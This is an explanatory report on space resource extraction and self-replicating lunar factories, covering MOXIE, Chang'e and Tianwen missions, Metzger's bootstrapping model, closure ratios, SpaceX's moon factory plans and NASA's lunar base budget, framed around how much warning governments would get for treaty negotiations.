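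PRIME-1 is thus weak evidence about drilling, since the problem was the landing, not the drill. The same drill design should fly again on NASA's VIPER rover, according to *TRIDENT Ice Mining Drill for Lunar Volatile Prospecting for PRIME-1 and VIPER* (Zacny, 2025). The accident also stopped a small private rover from collecting regolith to sell to NASA for $1, a sale meant to set a legal precedent. *Private mini rover aboard sideways Athena moon lander was ready to roll* reports that the rover survived the landing but could not get out of the lander.

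China's Chang'e-7 mission, which is to search for frozen water at Shackleton crater beside the Moon's south pole, has not yet launched. The China Manned Space Agency called off the flight the evening before its planned launch on 24 August 2026. A typhoon was probably one reason, and the mission will wait until at least 2027, according to *China delays ambitious Chang'e 7 mission to find water on the moon* (Kovac, 2026).

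A storm can delay a polar mission by a year because the lander runs on solar power and has to arrive just before a long bright period. *What Delayed China's Moon Mission?* (David, 2026) reports a preliminary Chinese estimate that such periods may add up to only about 100 days a year. *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026) confirms that the mission was still in China's plans in November. Until a lander measures the ice, nobody can say whether it would support a processing plant, or how large that plant could be.

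### Samples from asteroids

Collection from asteroids has gone better. Japan's Hayabusa2 touched down twice on the asteroid Ryugu in 2019, the second time near a crater it had blasted with a copper projectile to expose fresh material. It sent 5.4 grams back to Earth in December 2020. NASA's OSIRIS-REx held a sampling head against the asteroid Bennu for a few seconds in October 2020, blew nitrogen into the soil and trapped the material that flew up. Its capsule landed in September 2023 with 121.6 grams. The spacecraft weighed about 2.1 tonnes at launch, or 17 kg per gram returned. Both probes then set off for other asteroids.

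On 5 December 2026, China became the third country to sample an asteroid (Whitt, *China collects asteroid sample from 2016 HO3 Kamo'oalewa*, 2026). Its Tianwen-2 probe had arrived in July at Kamoʻoalewa, a small asteroid that stays near Earth as it orbits the Sun. The probe gathered its sample with brushes and fast jets of gas, and video from an onboard camera confirmed that it had collected material, according to People's Daily Online's *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (2026). It may collect more before it leaves in April 2027. The return capsule should reach Earth by the end of that year.

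All three missions practised skills that asteroid mining would need, especially steering close to a body with almost no gravity and touching a surface of unknown strength. None of them processed any material. Mining equipment would also have to stay attached to the asteroid while it dug, whereas these spacecraft left the surface within moments.

### Tests on the ground and the plan for Chang'e-8

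Laboratories have gone further with simulated regolith, an artificial soil with a composition like the Moon's. China's Deep Space Exploration Laboratory produced an average of 11.04 grams of oxygen an hour by running a current through a bath of molten salt and soil for an hour and a half. In a cold vacuum chamber, it also extracted up to 34.75 grams of water an hour from icy soil. These figures come from a paper by the team of Wu Weiren, chief designer of China's lunar programme, summarised by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *中国公布登月采矿路线图，就地取材建“太空加油站”* (2026).

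The oxygen rate is close to MOXIE's, and the whole run made about 17 grams. At that pace a tonne would take ten years.

In 2023, the American company Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells and wire from simulated regolith. Its reactor melts the regolith and passes a current through it, which separates out iron, silicon and aluminium and releases oxygen. Solar cells are an important product because a processing plant needs more power to expand. However, making a cell in a laboratory does not show that a robot could make thousands of them in lunar dust.

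In *深空资源原位利用技术研究发展综述*, a review of the whole field, Xi, Qi and Jiang (2026) judge that precise prospecting, large-scale mining and efficient conversion are still immature, and that nobody has proved the power systems in engineering practice. Purifying the oxygen is another hurdle. *From extraction to purification* (2026) compares several methods, including distillation at very low temperature and membranes, but the progress it reviews took place on Earth.

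The first attempt to process lunar soil on the Moon may be Chang'e-8, which China plans to launch around 2029 on a Long March 5. Its tasks include ISRU tests and a small experimental ecosystem. Wu's team wants to prove at least one method on the Moon before 2030, either extracting oxygen from regolith or extracting water from icy soil. A small production line beside China's planned research station would follow between 2030 and 2040, and large-scale use between 2040 and 2050 or later. The team warns that success in the laboratory does not guarantee success on the Moon.

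### What the companies have done

Companies have announced far more missions than they have flown, and none has brought anything back from an asteroid. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, the best-known asteroid mining firms of the 2010s, had both changed owners by early 2019 without visiting an asteroid. AstroForge, another American firm, launched its probe Odin in February 2025 and lost contact with it soon afterwards.

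Helium-3 has attracted a customer. This rare form of helium cools quantum computers and might one day fuel fusion reactors, and the solar wind has left traces of it in lunar soil. In *Commercial Space Is Humming Along. Let's Get Ready For Hyperdrive* (2026), Rob Meyerson, a founder of the American company Interlune, refers to the company's "$300 million sale of helium-3". Interlune has not yet mined any, so the sale is a promise to deliver. Meyerson has a business interest in sounding confident, but even he expects lunar businesses to need government support until transport becomes routine and cheap.

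The amount of soil processed is a better guide to the helium-3 trade than the mass payback ratio, because a few kilograms of helium-3 could pay for a very heavy plant. At ten parts per billion, a plausible concentration, extracting one kilogram means processing 100,000 tonnes of regolith, or about two hectares of ground to a depth of three metres. *月球氦-3资源利用技术研究进展与应用前瞻* (Lu Yi'an, Yao Xiaoyu and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy needed for extraction among the main obstacles and recommends work on Earth first, then tests on the Moon, then gradual expansion. A helium-3 business would need exclusive use of a lot of land long before it exported much mass.

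### Autonomy and remote control

People on Earth directed most of what these machines did. How much a machine must do without human direction depends largely on its distance from Earth. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so a person on Earth can slowly drive a lunar excavator, as Soviet operators drove the Lunokhod rovers in the early 1970s. The round trip to Mars takes 6 to 45 minutes.

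Even a short signal delay meant that Tianwen-2 had to make its final descent to the asteroid Kamoʻoalewa autonomously. Kamoʻoalewa stays roughly 38 to 100 times as far away as the Moon, so a signal takes 1.6 to 4.3 minutes to get there and back. The asteroid turns about once every 28 minutes, according to GeekRadar's *Tianwen-2 collects its first sample* (2026), so the sampling site would have moved through 20 to 55 degrees while the signal travelled. From a height of 30 metres, the probe therefore matched the rotation, lined itself up and descended without help. But this autonomy lasted only for one well-prepared task. People had chosen the site and had spent months studying how the asteroid spins, simulating the manoeuvre on the ground and rehearsing descents to various altitudes.

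A lunar mine could operate with much less autonomy, but it would need many more workers. Keeping one machine under control day and night takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave, so a thousand excavators would need five thousand operators. Such a mine could grow only as fast as its owner could hire and train them. Autonomy removes that limit, so it affects whether industry in space could grow explosively.

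The number of operators per machine and the hours between human commands would be better evidence of autonomy than a video of a robot digging, since a person may be steering the robot. A plant that dug and refined for a month without instructions would differ in kind from MOXIE, which never ran for more than a few hours at a time, including warm-up.

Repairs may be the hardest part of running a plant without people. Suppose a plant has a serious fault every 500 hours on average, and its robots can fix a share q of those faults. It will then last an average of 500/(1 − q) hours before a fault stops it for good. The robots would have to fix about 96% of faults, or 24 of every 25, for the plant to last an average of 12,700 hours, the time an independent MOXIE would need to make its own weight in oxygen. The 500-hour interval is only an illustration, but dust, extreme cold and moving parts make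 frequent faults likely. An observer would therefore learn more from the share of faults that robots fix without human help than from any single day's output.

### The step that matters in a negotiation

The bargaining would change most if a plant began supplying another mission. Once a lander depends on oxygen from a plant near the lunar south pole, the lander's operator, like the plant's owner, has something to lose from new rules. That dependence could be strong. Huxiu cites an American estimate that refuelling on the Moon with local oxygen would raise a lander's payload from 100 tonnes to about 550 tonnes. In *地月空间资源开发的战略前景*, Lu Wenqiang, Yang Honglun and colleagues (2026) at the Deep Space Exploration Laboratory expect that whoever leads in technology may dominate both the allocation of resources and the making of rules.

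By the time a plant has customers, however, it already occupies its site, and much of the warning time has gone. Months of unattended operation would be a better warning sign because they would come earlier and settle the main technical doubt, even though they would create fewer vested interests than customers do.

One success proves little by itself. The Soviet probe Luna 16 brought back 101 grams of lunar soil without a crew in 1970, and the Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kg, yet no lunar industry followed in the next half-century. MOXIE beat its targets, but three years after its last run no successor is operating on Mars. A mine would have to keep working within a budget as its parts wore out, without a demonstration's new equipment and team of engineers watching every reading. Stronger evidence would be a second plant at a different site, or a crew leaving for the Moon without enough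 oxygen to get home, because nobody would take that risk with a plant they did not trust.

### Years apart, or all at once

In a slow takeoff, the steps should come years apart and be easy to track. If China kept to its plan, Chang'e-8 would process lunar soil in about 2029, eleven years before large-scale use could begin. Even if an agreement took as long to reach signature as the Law of the Sea did, that would leave two years to spare. If governments waited for the production line and it opened in 2035, they would have five years, enough for something like the Outer Space Treaty. Both figures assume that the window stays open until large-scale use begins, though the best sites might be taken well before then. Delays like Chang'e-7's add time, but they also encourage governments to stop paying attention.

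In a fast takeoff, AI systems could design a plant and do most of the testing in simulation. The first full demonstration might then be the first deployment, so that one landing completes several steps. China already treats "intelligent autonomous mining" as a priority for 2026 to 2030 in its Tiangong Kaiwu project, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Project to Boost Space Resource Development* (2026). This is one research goal among many under ordinary progress, but with much better AI it could mature within a single planning period.

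Simulation needs data, though, and there is very little on lunar ice. Without good data, designers can misjudge a surface. When OSIRIS-REx touched the asteroid Bennu, the ground gave way like loose gravel and the sampling head sank about half a metre, which its designers had not expected. A builder in a hurry would probably still send a prospector first, but an actor with Starship might do without one, because it could use the 100-tonne payload to land several different plants at once and keep whichever worked.

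Remote control also makes activity on the Moon harder to interpret. JPL reports that the Mars rover Perseverance has already completed a drive planned by AI. If AI on Earth replaced the human operators of lunar machines, the time between human commands could jump from one hour to thousands without a new launch or any visible change on the surface. An inspector would have to look in the control room to detect the change.

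Polar light limits the pace of solar-powered extraction, even with better software. A solar-powered prospector that landed in one bright season could return results within weeks, but a plant designed around its findings might have to wait for the next bright season, about a year later. Negotiators would have only that year of warning, and the quickest treaty in the earlier comparison, on Antarctica, took 1.6 years to reach signature. A nuclear-powered plant would not have to wait for the light.

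## Factories that build more factories

Even if a mine could run for months without people, its owner would have to send more machines from Earth to expand it. A factory that made its own machines could start with equipment light enough to launch on one or two rockets, then double in size again and again. Engineers have been designing such factories for the Moon since 1980, but nobody has built one, even on Earth.

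Factories that build more factories could give one actor an enormous lead and end its need for others, which would remove two of the main reasons to negotiate. How soon that could happen depends on how much of itself a factory can make, and how fast.

### From von Neumann to a 100-tonne seed

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machines that reproduce. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with its instructions on a memory tape. The machine picks up a part, checks whether the instructions require it, and either puts it back or attaches it to the growing copy. Once the body is complete, the machine copies the tape into it and switches it on. Because the machine duplicates the tape, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This answered a common objection that a self-reproducing machine would need a description of itself that contained a description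 of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann later gave a rigorous proof for a more abstract model, a grid of cells that can each take 29 states.

Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, point out a weakness in the first model, where the sea supplies finished parts. If the parts are complex enough, reproduction becomes trivial. A robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could count as having reproduced. They therefore set out a series of milestones in which a system first copies itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, then does so while also making something useful, then works from feedstock alone, and finally works from raw materials alone, as a lunar factory would have to.

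NASA became interested in factories that could copy themselves in June 1979, when a workshop considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon with 100 tonnes of equipment. The group calculated that an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years, while one that copied itself would take less than 20. That September, NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, said in a speech that the technology was already available and that development could take "a decade or so" (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

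Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a self-replicating factory designed in a 1980 NASA summer study. The initial equipment, or seed, weighs 100 tonnes. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it. A chemical plant extracts elements from the soil with acid, a workshop casts and laser-cuts parts, and an assembly section puts them together. A central computer runs the factory under a canopy of solar cells, and radio beacons guide the robots outside. Of the seed's mass, the paving robots account for 12 tonnes, the mining robots for 4.4 and the mobile assembly and repair robots for 4. The factory takes a year to unpack and then makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

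Freitas and Zachary calculate that after 18 years of growth the factory could produce more than four billion tonnes a year, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. They reach this figure by generously assuming that every existing machine can help build the next copy without getting in the others' way, so that the factory in effect doubles about every eight months. If each unit builds only its own replica, the factory doubles once a year, and output after 18 years is about 13 million tonnes a year, about 1/300 as much. The 100 tonnes and the one-year copying time were trial values, which the designers then checked for plausibility.

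Other engineers estimated a lower mass. *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) outlines a 37-tonne lunar installation whose machine shop would build a second process plant, machine shop and launcher in 90 days. NASA's new leadership declined to fund the summer study's plan, and Frosch wrote in 1983 that he knew of nobody working seriously on the subject. Anyone who treated his 1979 speech as a warning would have been at least 37 years early.

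### A seed of eight tonnes

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in a journal in 2013), by a team at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, proposes a much lighter system. The first generation of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and cannot copy itself. It consists of a two-tonne power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly. It turns 20 kg of regolith an hour into 4 kg of parts.

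The second generation of machines is made from such poor alloys that it weighs two and a half times as much as the first for the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare the plan to starting with the machines of the 1700s and working forward to the present, with Earth supplying the knowledge and the difficult parts.

| Generation | What the industry makes on the Moon | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
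| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2 | The same in larger amounts, then plastics and rubber | Boxes of electronics |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, circuit boards | Chips |
| 4 | Advanced materials, machines for making chips | Chips for those machines |
| 5 | Its own chips, robots for export to the asteroids | About 1% |
| 6 | Everything | None |

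The model has two main versions, both with two years between generations. In the faster one, a total of 41 tonnes landed from Earth grows into an industry with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. In the slower one, only 12 tonnes are landed and the industry reaches 156 tonnes and 60 robots, with large-scale growth about eight years later. People on Earth operate the robots at first, and the robots become more autonomous with each generation.

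These results are sensitive to the assumptions. The model's printers make 0.5 kg an hour, but commercial printers made 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour when the team was writing. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two, though the team expects casting to be faster than printing. Robots that worked at a third of the assumed speed would double the landed mass to 83 tonnes. With sunlight for 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth would fall by more than a factor of ten.

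Designers also disagree about power. Metzger's first generation needs about 8 kW per tonne of equipment. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) assumes 2 MW for a 20-tonne factory module, or 100 kW per tonne, and proposes nuclear fission so the factory can work through the lunar night. If the higher figure is right, a growing factory has to devote much more of its production to power plants.

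The idea recently reached a new audience through *Import AI 480*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In it, Clark (2026) summarises the Metzger paper and estimates that Starship could deliver the 12 to 41 tonnes for $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices, or more than $100 million a tonne. This covers transport only. Metzger and colleagues also left out the cost of developing the machines and paying their operators. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) includes hardware development and a crewed outpost to support the work, and puts the total at less than 30% of the space station partners' civil space budgets. A group of rich states could afford this, and perhaps one could alone, but it is less certain that the machines would work.

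### What each extra nine of closure buys

A factory that starts at mass M₀ and doubles every d years has a mass of M₀ × 2^(t/d) after t years. If it can make only a share c of its own mass, called its closure ratio, each new tonne of factory contains 1 − c tonnes from Earth, so one tonne of imports supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new factory.

If each copy of a factory needs parts from Earth, imports have to grow as fast as the factory does. An article in *Space Solar Power Review* covers the case where 10% of each copy's mass comes from Earth. After n doublings there are 2ⁿ − 1 new copies, so ten doublings of a 100-tonne factory would take 10,230 tonnes of imports, more than three times the payload mass launched worldwide in 2025.

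Suppose instead that the owner can land 1,000 tonnes a year and the factory could otherwise double every year. The factory will grow exponentially until it needs more than 1,000 tonnes of imports a year, and after that it can add only a fixed amount each year. This change happens when its mass reaches 1,000 × d/((1 − c) × ln 2) tonnes.

| Closure ratio | New plant per tonne imported | Imports to grow from 100 tonnes to a million | Mass at which imports limit growth | Years to get there from 100 tonnes |
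|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | 14,000 tonnes | 7 |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 140,000 tonnes | 10.5 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 1.4 million tonnes | 14 |

Each extra nine of closure multiplies the possible size by ten but postpones the limit by only 3.3 doublings, or little more than three months if the factory doubled every month. Anything short of full closure thus leaves the factory's owner dependent on cargo from Earth, and any other states that made the cargo could use that dependence in negotiations. Advanced chips, for example, come from a handful of countries, so a lunar industry that needed them would give its owner a reason to stay on good terms with the suppliers. The United States similarly needed other countries' ground stations for Intelsat.

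This dependence may be weaker than it looks. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its sale of shares, mentions Terafab, a chip-making initiative with a long-term goal of producing a terawatt of computing hardware a year. An actor that made its own chips on Earth could supply its own imports and also stockpile them. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes a single probe that carries enough "vitamins", as engineers call the imported parts, for 3,000 replicating robots. Asteroid material would make up 95% to 99% of each robot, and the colony would need no further deliveries until the vitamins ran out.

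The closure ratio is also easy to inflate, because it measures mass. A factory consisting of 10 tonnes of imported machinery and 990 tonnes of locally made paving would have a closure ratio of 99%, even if it could not make a single machine. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) uses a stricter test, under which a factory has doubled only when its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled. A company's claim of 95% closure is hard to interpret without knowing which parts make up the other 5%.

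### Why chips and precision parts come last

Electronics make up about 390 kg, or 5%, of Metzger's 7.7-tonne seed. A factory that made everything else would have a closure ratio of about 95%. Chips are so light that importing them costs little at first, whereas making them takes lithography machines, pure chemicals and dust-free rooms. Metzger's third generation has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the seed, largely to prepare those rooms. This effort is worthwhile only once the industry is so large that even its chips are too heavy to ship.

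Rare ingredients also make full closure harder. Freitas and Zachary calculated that a factory would have to process 2 to 14 tonnes of lunar soil per tonne of product to supply the first 90% of the material. Reaching 100% would take 45 tonnes for their own design, which uses only 18 elements, and 2,984 tonnes for a factory that uses the 84 elements of American industry. They concluded that importing the last 5% to 10% might be cheaper.

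Precision parts such as bearings are difficult for a different reason. A worn or crude machine tends to make cruder parts, so errors build up from copy to copy unless the factory can measure and correct them. The instruments for doing so also need precise parts. Freitas and Zachary describe the general problem that each machine added to make a missing part may itself need parts the factory can't make. The parts list stays finite only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. At an average of 0.9, the list would still grow to ten times its original length.

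Designers can avoid some of this by keeping the factory simple. The asteroid proposal uses mechanical computers and manufacturing methods from the 18th and 19th centuries for its helper machines, because these tolerate rougher parts. Such a factory would probably be slower and less capable than one with modern controls.

### What machines can copy in 2026

No existing system is far up the 1982 ladder. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, announced in 1980 that it would open a plant where robots made other robots, with 100 supervisors and $70 million of output in the first year. Fanuc still uses its own robots to make robots, but robots are only one kind of equipment a factory needs. Other companies supply the steel, chips and bearings, and people plan, repair and extend the plant.

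A factory can be highly automated without making any of its own machines. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that needs very few people on its production lines. The factory makes none of the machines it uses, so its closure ratio is zero. It is still evidence that machines can run for long periods with little help, which a lunar factory would also need.

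RepRap, an open-source 3D printer from 2008, prints many of its own plastic parts. Its owner has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer. The design spread quickly because people did this difficult work.

Laboratory machines have assembled copies of themselves, but from ready-made parts. In 2005, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a stack of four motorised cubes that built a second stack in about two and a half minutes from cubes the engineers supplied. In 2021, American researchers showed that small clusters of frog cells can sweep loose cells together into new clusters. These clusters resemble von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts and share its weakness, because they do not make the cells they assemble.

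The world economy is the only industrial system with full closure, meaning that its machines can together make all of its machines, and it includes billions of people. Freitas and Zachary noted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. That is still true, so seed masses of 8 or 100 tonnes are guesses.

### SpaceX's satellite factories on the Moon

On 4 August 2026, in SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, Elon Musk told investors that the company would land "a lot of tonnage" on the Moon and build factories there with the help of robots. The factories would make satellites for AI computing, and an electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver would throw them into space without rockets. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) reports that he said this could scale to 1,000 times Earth's economy, or perhaps a million times,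 "in terms of intelligence launched to space". He promised it would happen "faster than you think", according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*.

*Pure insanity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's filings describe a plan to extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar regolith. Chips and some other materials would come from Earth, but most of each satellite would be made from lunar material. If a tenth of each satellite's mass were imported, a 100-tonne delivery would be enough for a thousand one-tonne satellites.

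That figure is for the satellites, not the factory. A factory that makes 90% of each satellite but none of its own equipment can grow only when SpaceX lands more equipment. Justin Lewis-Weber proposed a lunar factory in 2016 that would copy itself. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) summarises the plan: a small seed would first copy itself, then make parts for solar power satellites and a mass driver to launch them. SpaceX's plan has the same products and launcher, but it is unclear how much copying it involves. Gerut reports that SpaceX would ship the mass driver's components from Earth. Musk said on the call that robots would "scale up manufacturing on the moon", making it possible to build the driver there. Only Musk's version has a factory that expands itself, and he gave no details of the robots.

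SpaceX is much more cautious when it writes to investors. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* quotes a warning from the prospectus that the company's plans for lunar industry are in early stages, rely on "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". Securities law encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, so this warning does not show that SpaceX expects to fail. Other passages are more specific and therefore more informative. SpaceX defines the mass driver as something "we intend to build" and acknowledges that its lunar goals require refuelling in orbit, which it has not yet done.

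Outside experts have not dismissed the idea of manufacturing on the Moon. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that it was not ludicrous and would probably make economic sense. Jim Cantrell, SpaceX's first vice president of business development, called the plan "pure insanity" but also feasible, and told Gerut that it would need nuclear power to get through the 14-day lunar night. Jaret Matthews, who left SpaceX to found the rover company Astrolab, listed abrasive, electrically charged dust and extreme temperature swings among the obstacles. All three were judging whether someone could build a factory on the Moon, and did not address whether that factory could build another.

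### From announcement to commitment

Musk's past announcements have been poor guides to what SpaceX would do next. In 2025 he aimed to send five uncrewed Starships carrying Tesla robots to Mars in 2026, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* (2026). In February 2026 he wrote that SpaceX had already shifted its focus to "a self-growing city on the Moon", according to The Space Review. A former SpaceX engineer told Gerut that Musk is usually off by a few years. Judging by this record, the lunar plan indicates SpaceX's intended direction, but its dates are unreliable.

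An announced plan becomes a commitment when abandoning it would be expensive. SpaceX's accounts do not yet show such a commitment to lunar manufacturing. Its capital expenditures in 2025 were $20.7 billion, of which $12.7 billion went to AI, $4.2 billion to its satellite internet business and $3.8 billion to its space segment, which includes Starship. The breakdown has no line for lunar manufacturing.

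SpaceX's accounts might reveal a large factory but not a seed factory, which would be cheap by the company's standards. Clark's estimate of the cost of delivering Metzger's equipment equals 7% to 20% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025, and the company could spread that cost over several years within its Starship budget.

Orders for equipment with no other use would be better evidence. A satellite company needs solar cells and robots anyway, but it does not need a regolith refinery, a mass driver or a reactor for the lunar surface. An order for a refinery is probably the best evidence of the three, since NASA and others also want lunar reactors. A long vacuum-chamber test of the whole production chain, from simulated regolith to working machine parts, would be even stronger evidence. It would be expensive, and an engineer could calculate a closure ratio from the results.

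Contracts can also commit a company, if a customer has paid and can claim damages. Astrolab has a $219 million NASA contract, and in August it was planning to launch a rover before the end of the year. Nobody has announced a comparable contract for a satellite made on the Moon. If SpaceX signed one with a delivery date and a penalty, the contract would be better evidence of what the company expects than another earnings call.

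### How large a head start could become

The argument about speed began with structures much larger than a lunar factory. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, worked out how a civilisation could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. In their scenario, collecting the material takes 31 years, with 99% of it arriving in the last four, and the whole project takes about 36. They assumed each collector takes five years to build and did not account for what refining materials and building infrastructure would require.

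Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, adapted their model to asteroids, and the eightyfold cost of starting four years late comes from that version. If the pioneer had spent $500 million, the rival would have to spend $40 billion. A factor of 80 in four years corresponds to a doubling time of 7.6 months. Metzger and colleagues assume that a mature space industry triples every year, which gives a factor of 81 over four years. The match is weak evidence for either growth rate, since neither comes from a working machine. Stone's factor for five years is 150, while steady growth would give 240, so the pioneer's growth is already slowing in that model.

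If factory capacity doubles every d years, a rival who starts L years late with the same technology needs a seed factory 2^(L/d) times as large as the leader's original one to match the leader immediately.

| Doubling time | Extra investment if one year late | Extra investment if four years late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 80 times |
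| 1 month | 4,096 times | 280 trillion times |

One person replied to Stone that even these timescales are too long. Mercury's mass is roughly 10²³ kg, so a colony of 10⁹ kg would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, which takes 46.5 doublings. At one doubling a month, that is about four years instead of decades. They acknowledged that the calculation ignores limits such as getting rid of waste heat. It also starts with a colony of a million tonnes, which would take more than 300 years to launch at the 2025 rate. Growing to that size from a 100-tonne seed would take just over 13 more doublings, or about 13 months at the same pace but 27 years at two years per doubling.

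Stone agreed that five years was very conservative for building a collector, and guessed that days or weeks might be enough. He thought the limit was more likely to be a scarce material, such as one needed for onboard computers or the argon that some spacecraft engines use as propellant. This is again the problem of the last few per cent, because the growth of a factory that doubles monthly on common metals will soon be limited by the supply of whatever it cannot make.

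A sceptic objected that most of the necessary technology does not exist. The groups that work on lunar oxygen, power transmission and robotics are separate and short of money, and a self-building factory in deep space is as far from their work as a modern battery plant is from a medieval smithy. The evidence from 2026 supports this objection, as no machine has yet copied itself from raw materials even in a laboratory, where engineers can easily fix it.

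But the sceptic and the optimist may both be right, because they are talking about different periods. Growth can't start until the missing technology exists, and its speed after that depends on the doubling time. Both views are consistent with a long wait followed by very fast growth. In that case the growth curve would give little warning, and an observer would have to watch for the missing technology instead.

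Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead" over any that followed. That follows only if both grow at the same rate and neither runs into a limit. Suppose the leader doubles every year, and a rival with an equal seed starts four years later but doubles every nine months because it has studied the leader's mistakes. The rival catches up in mass 12 years after it starts, but by then each has grown about 65,000-fold and the leader may have taken the best sites.

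### Warning under slow and fast takeoff

In a slow takeoff, partial closure should last for years and leave visible traces. An outsider could estimate how much a company makes locally by comparing the cargo it lands with the growth of its plant in satellite images. On Metzger's two-year schedule, full closure comes about 12 years after the first landing. Negotiators who began at the landing could get a treaty signed before then even if it took nine years, as the Law of the Sea did. If they waited until the third generation was making circuit boards, they would have about six years left, enough for something like the Outer Space Treaty. The slower version of the model would give them more time.

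The main danger in that case is complacency. Partial closure is likely to produce a series of announcements about lunar bricks, solar cells and aluminium, which would be real progress but still far from a factory that needs no supplies from Earth. The indicator to watch is a fall in imports per tonne of new machinery while the plant keeps growing, because a company can make its paving locally for decades and still depend on imports.

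In a fast takeoff, self-replication may begin as the window closes rather than before. If AI could design the missing machines and run the factory, and each doubling took a month, a 100-tonne seed factory would pass a million tonnes in just over 13 months, less time than the Antarctic Treaty took to negotiate. Even if governments recognised the first copy on the day it began work, they would probably not yet have convened a conference when the outcome became clear.

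Earlier evidence would have to come from Earth. Before trusting a seed factory on the Moon, people would want to see one work in a desert or a large vacuum chamber, and the 1980 team urged NASA to start with that kind of laboratory demonstration. A machine that copied itself from feedstock without human help would be a more important warning than anything now planned for the lunar surface. However, the test could take place inside a private building, and its owner might have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

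A fast-growing factory that still needed imported chips would give one more visible sign: its supply flights. With 99% closure and monthly doubling, a 100-tonne seed would need only about a tonne of imports in its first month but more than 1,000 tonnes in its eleventh. Unless the owner had stockpiled chips on the Moon, those flights would be impossible to hide, but other states would have only a few months to respond.

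## Public money for lunar bases and industry

Governments pay for most missions to the Moon, and they usually commit the money years before anything lands. Their budgets should therefore give earlier warning than landings or tonnes of processed soil. But a government can announce a lunar base while committing almost no money to it. In 2026 the United States priced a base at $30 billion, set a $10 billion ceiling on deliveries to it, and signed contracts worth about $2.5 billion.

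### NASA's base

NASA presented its plan for a Moon base in March 2026. Astronomy's *NASA's $30B plan to build a Moon base* reports a budget of $10 billion for each of three phases. Until 2028, NASA will scout sites near the south pole and try to make landings routine. It will then install power, communications and transport, and from about 2032 it will build what a permanent crew needs. The Fiscal Times' *NASA Plans $30 Billion Moon Base* (2026) reports that Japan is to contribute to the second phase, and Italy and Canada to the third.

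Congress has not provided the $30 billion. It approves funding one year at a time, and for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, it gave $7.8 billion to Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The White House asked for $8.5 billion for fiscal year 2027. By late November Congress had not passed a budget for that year, and a stopgap law that expires on 11 December was funding NASA (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*).

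The dispute over NASA's budget is mostly about science, not the Moon. The White House requested $18.8 billion for the whole agency, which Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, calls the lowest in 66 years after inflation. A House committee approved $24.4 billion, and a Senate draft has $24.9 billion, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives Artemis $8.3 billion, slightly less than the White House requested. Artemis's share of NASA's budget, now 32%, would rise to 45% under the White House request but only 33% under the Senate draft.

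In November, NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for deliveries to the Moon over the next decade, according to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026). NASA may order up to $10 billion in deliveries but has not set the money aside. None of it had been spent when lunar companies' shares jumped by double digits overnight, according to *NASA Says Bezos' Blue Origin Can Compete For Up to $10 Billion* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

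NASA may have raised the contract's ceiling from the $6 billion it planned in March to $10 billion because it had underestimated the cost, rather than because it wanted a bigger base. Novaspace's *CLPS 2.0* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, puts the $6 billion ceiling at about $91 million per mission, compared with $129 million under NASA's first delivery programme, even though each lander would have to carry far more cargo. If the number of missions has not changed, $10 billion would pay about $150 million for each.

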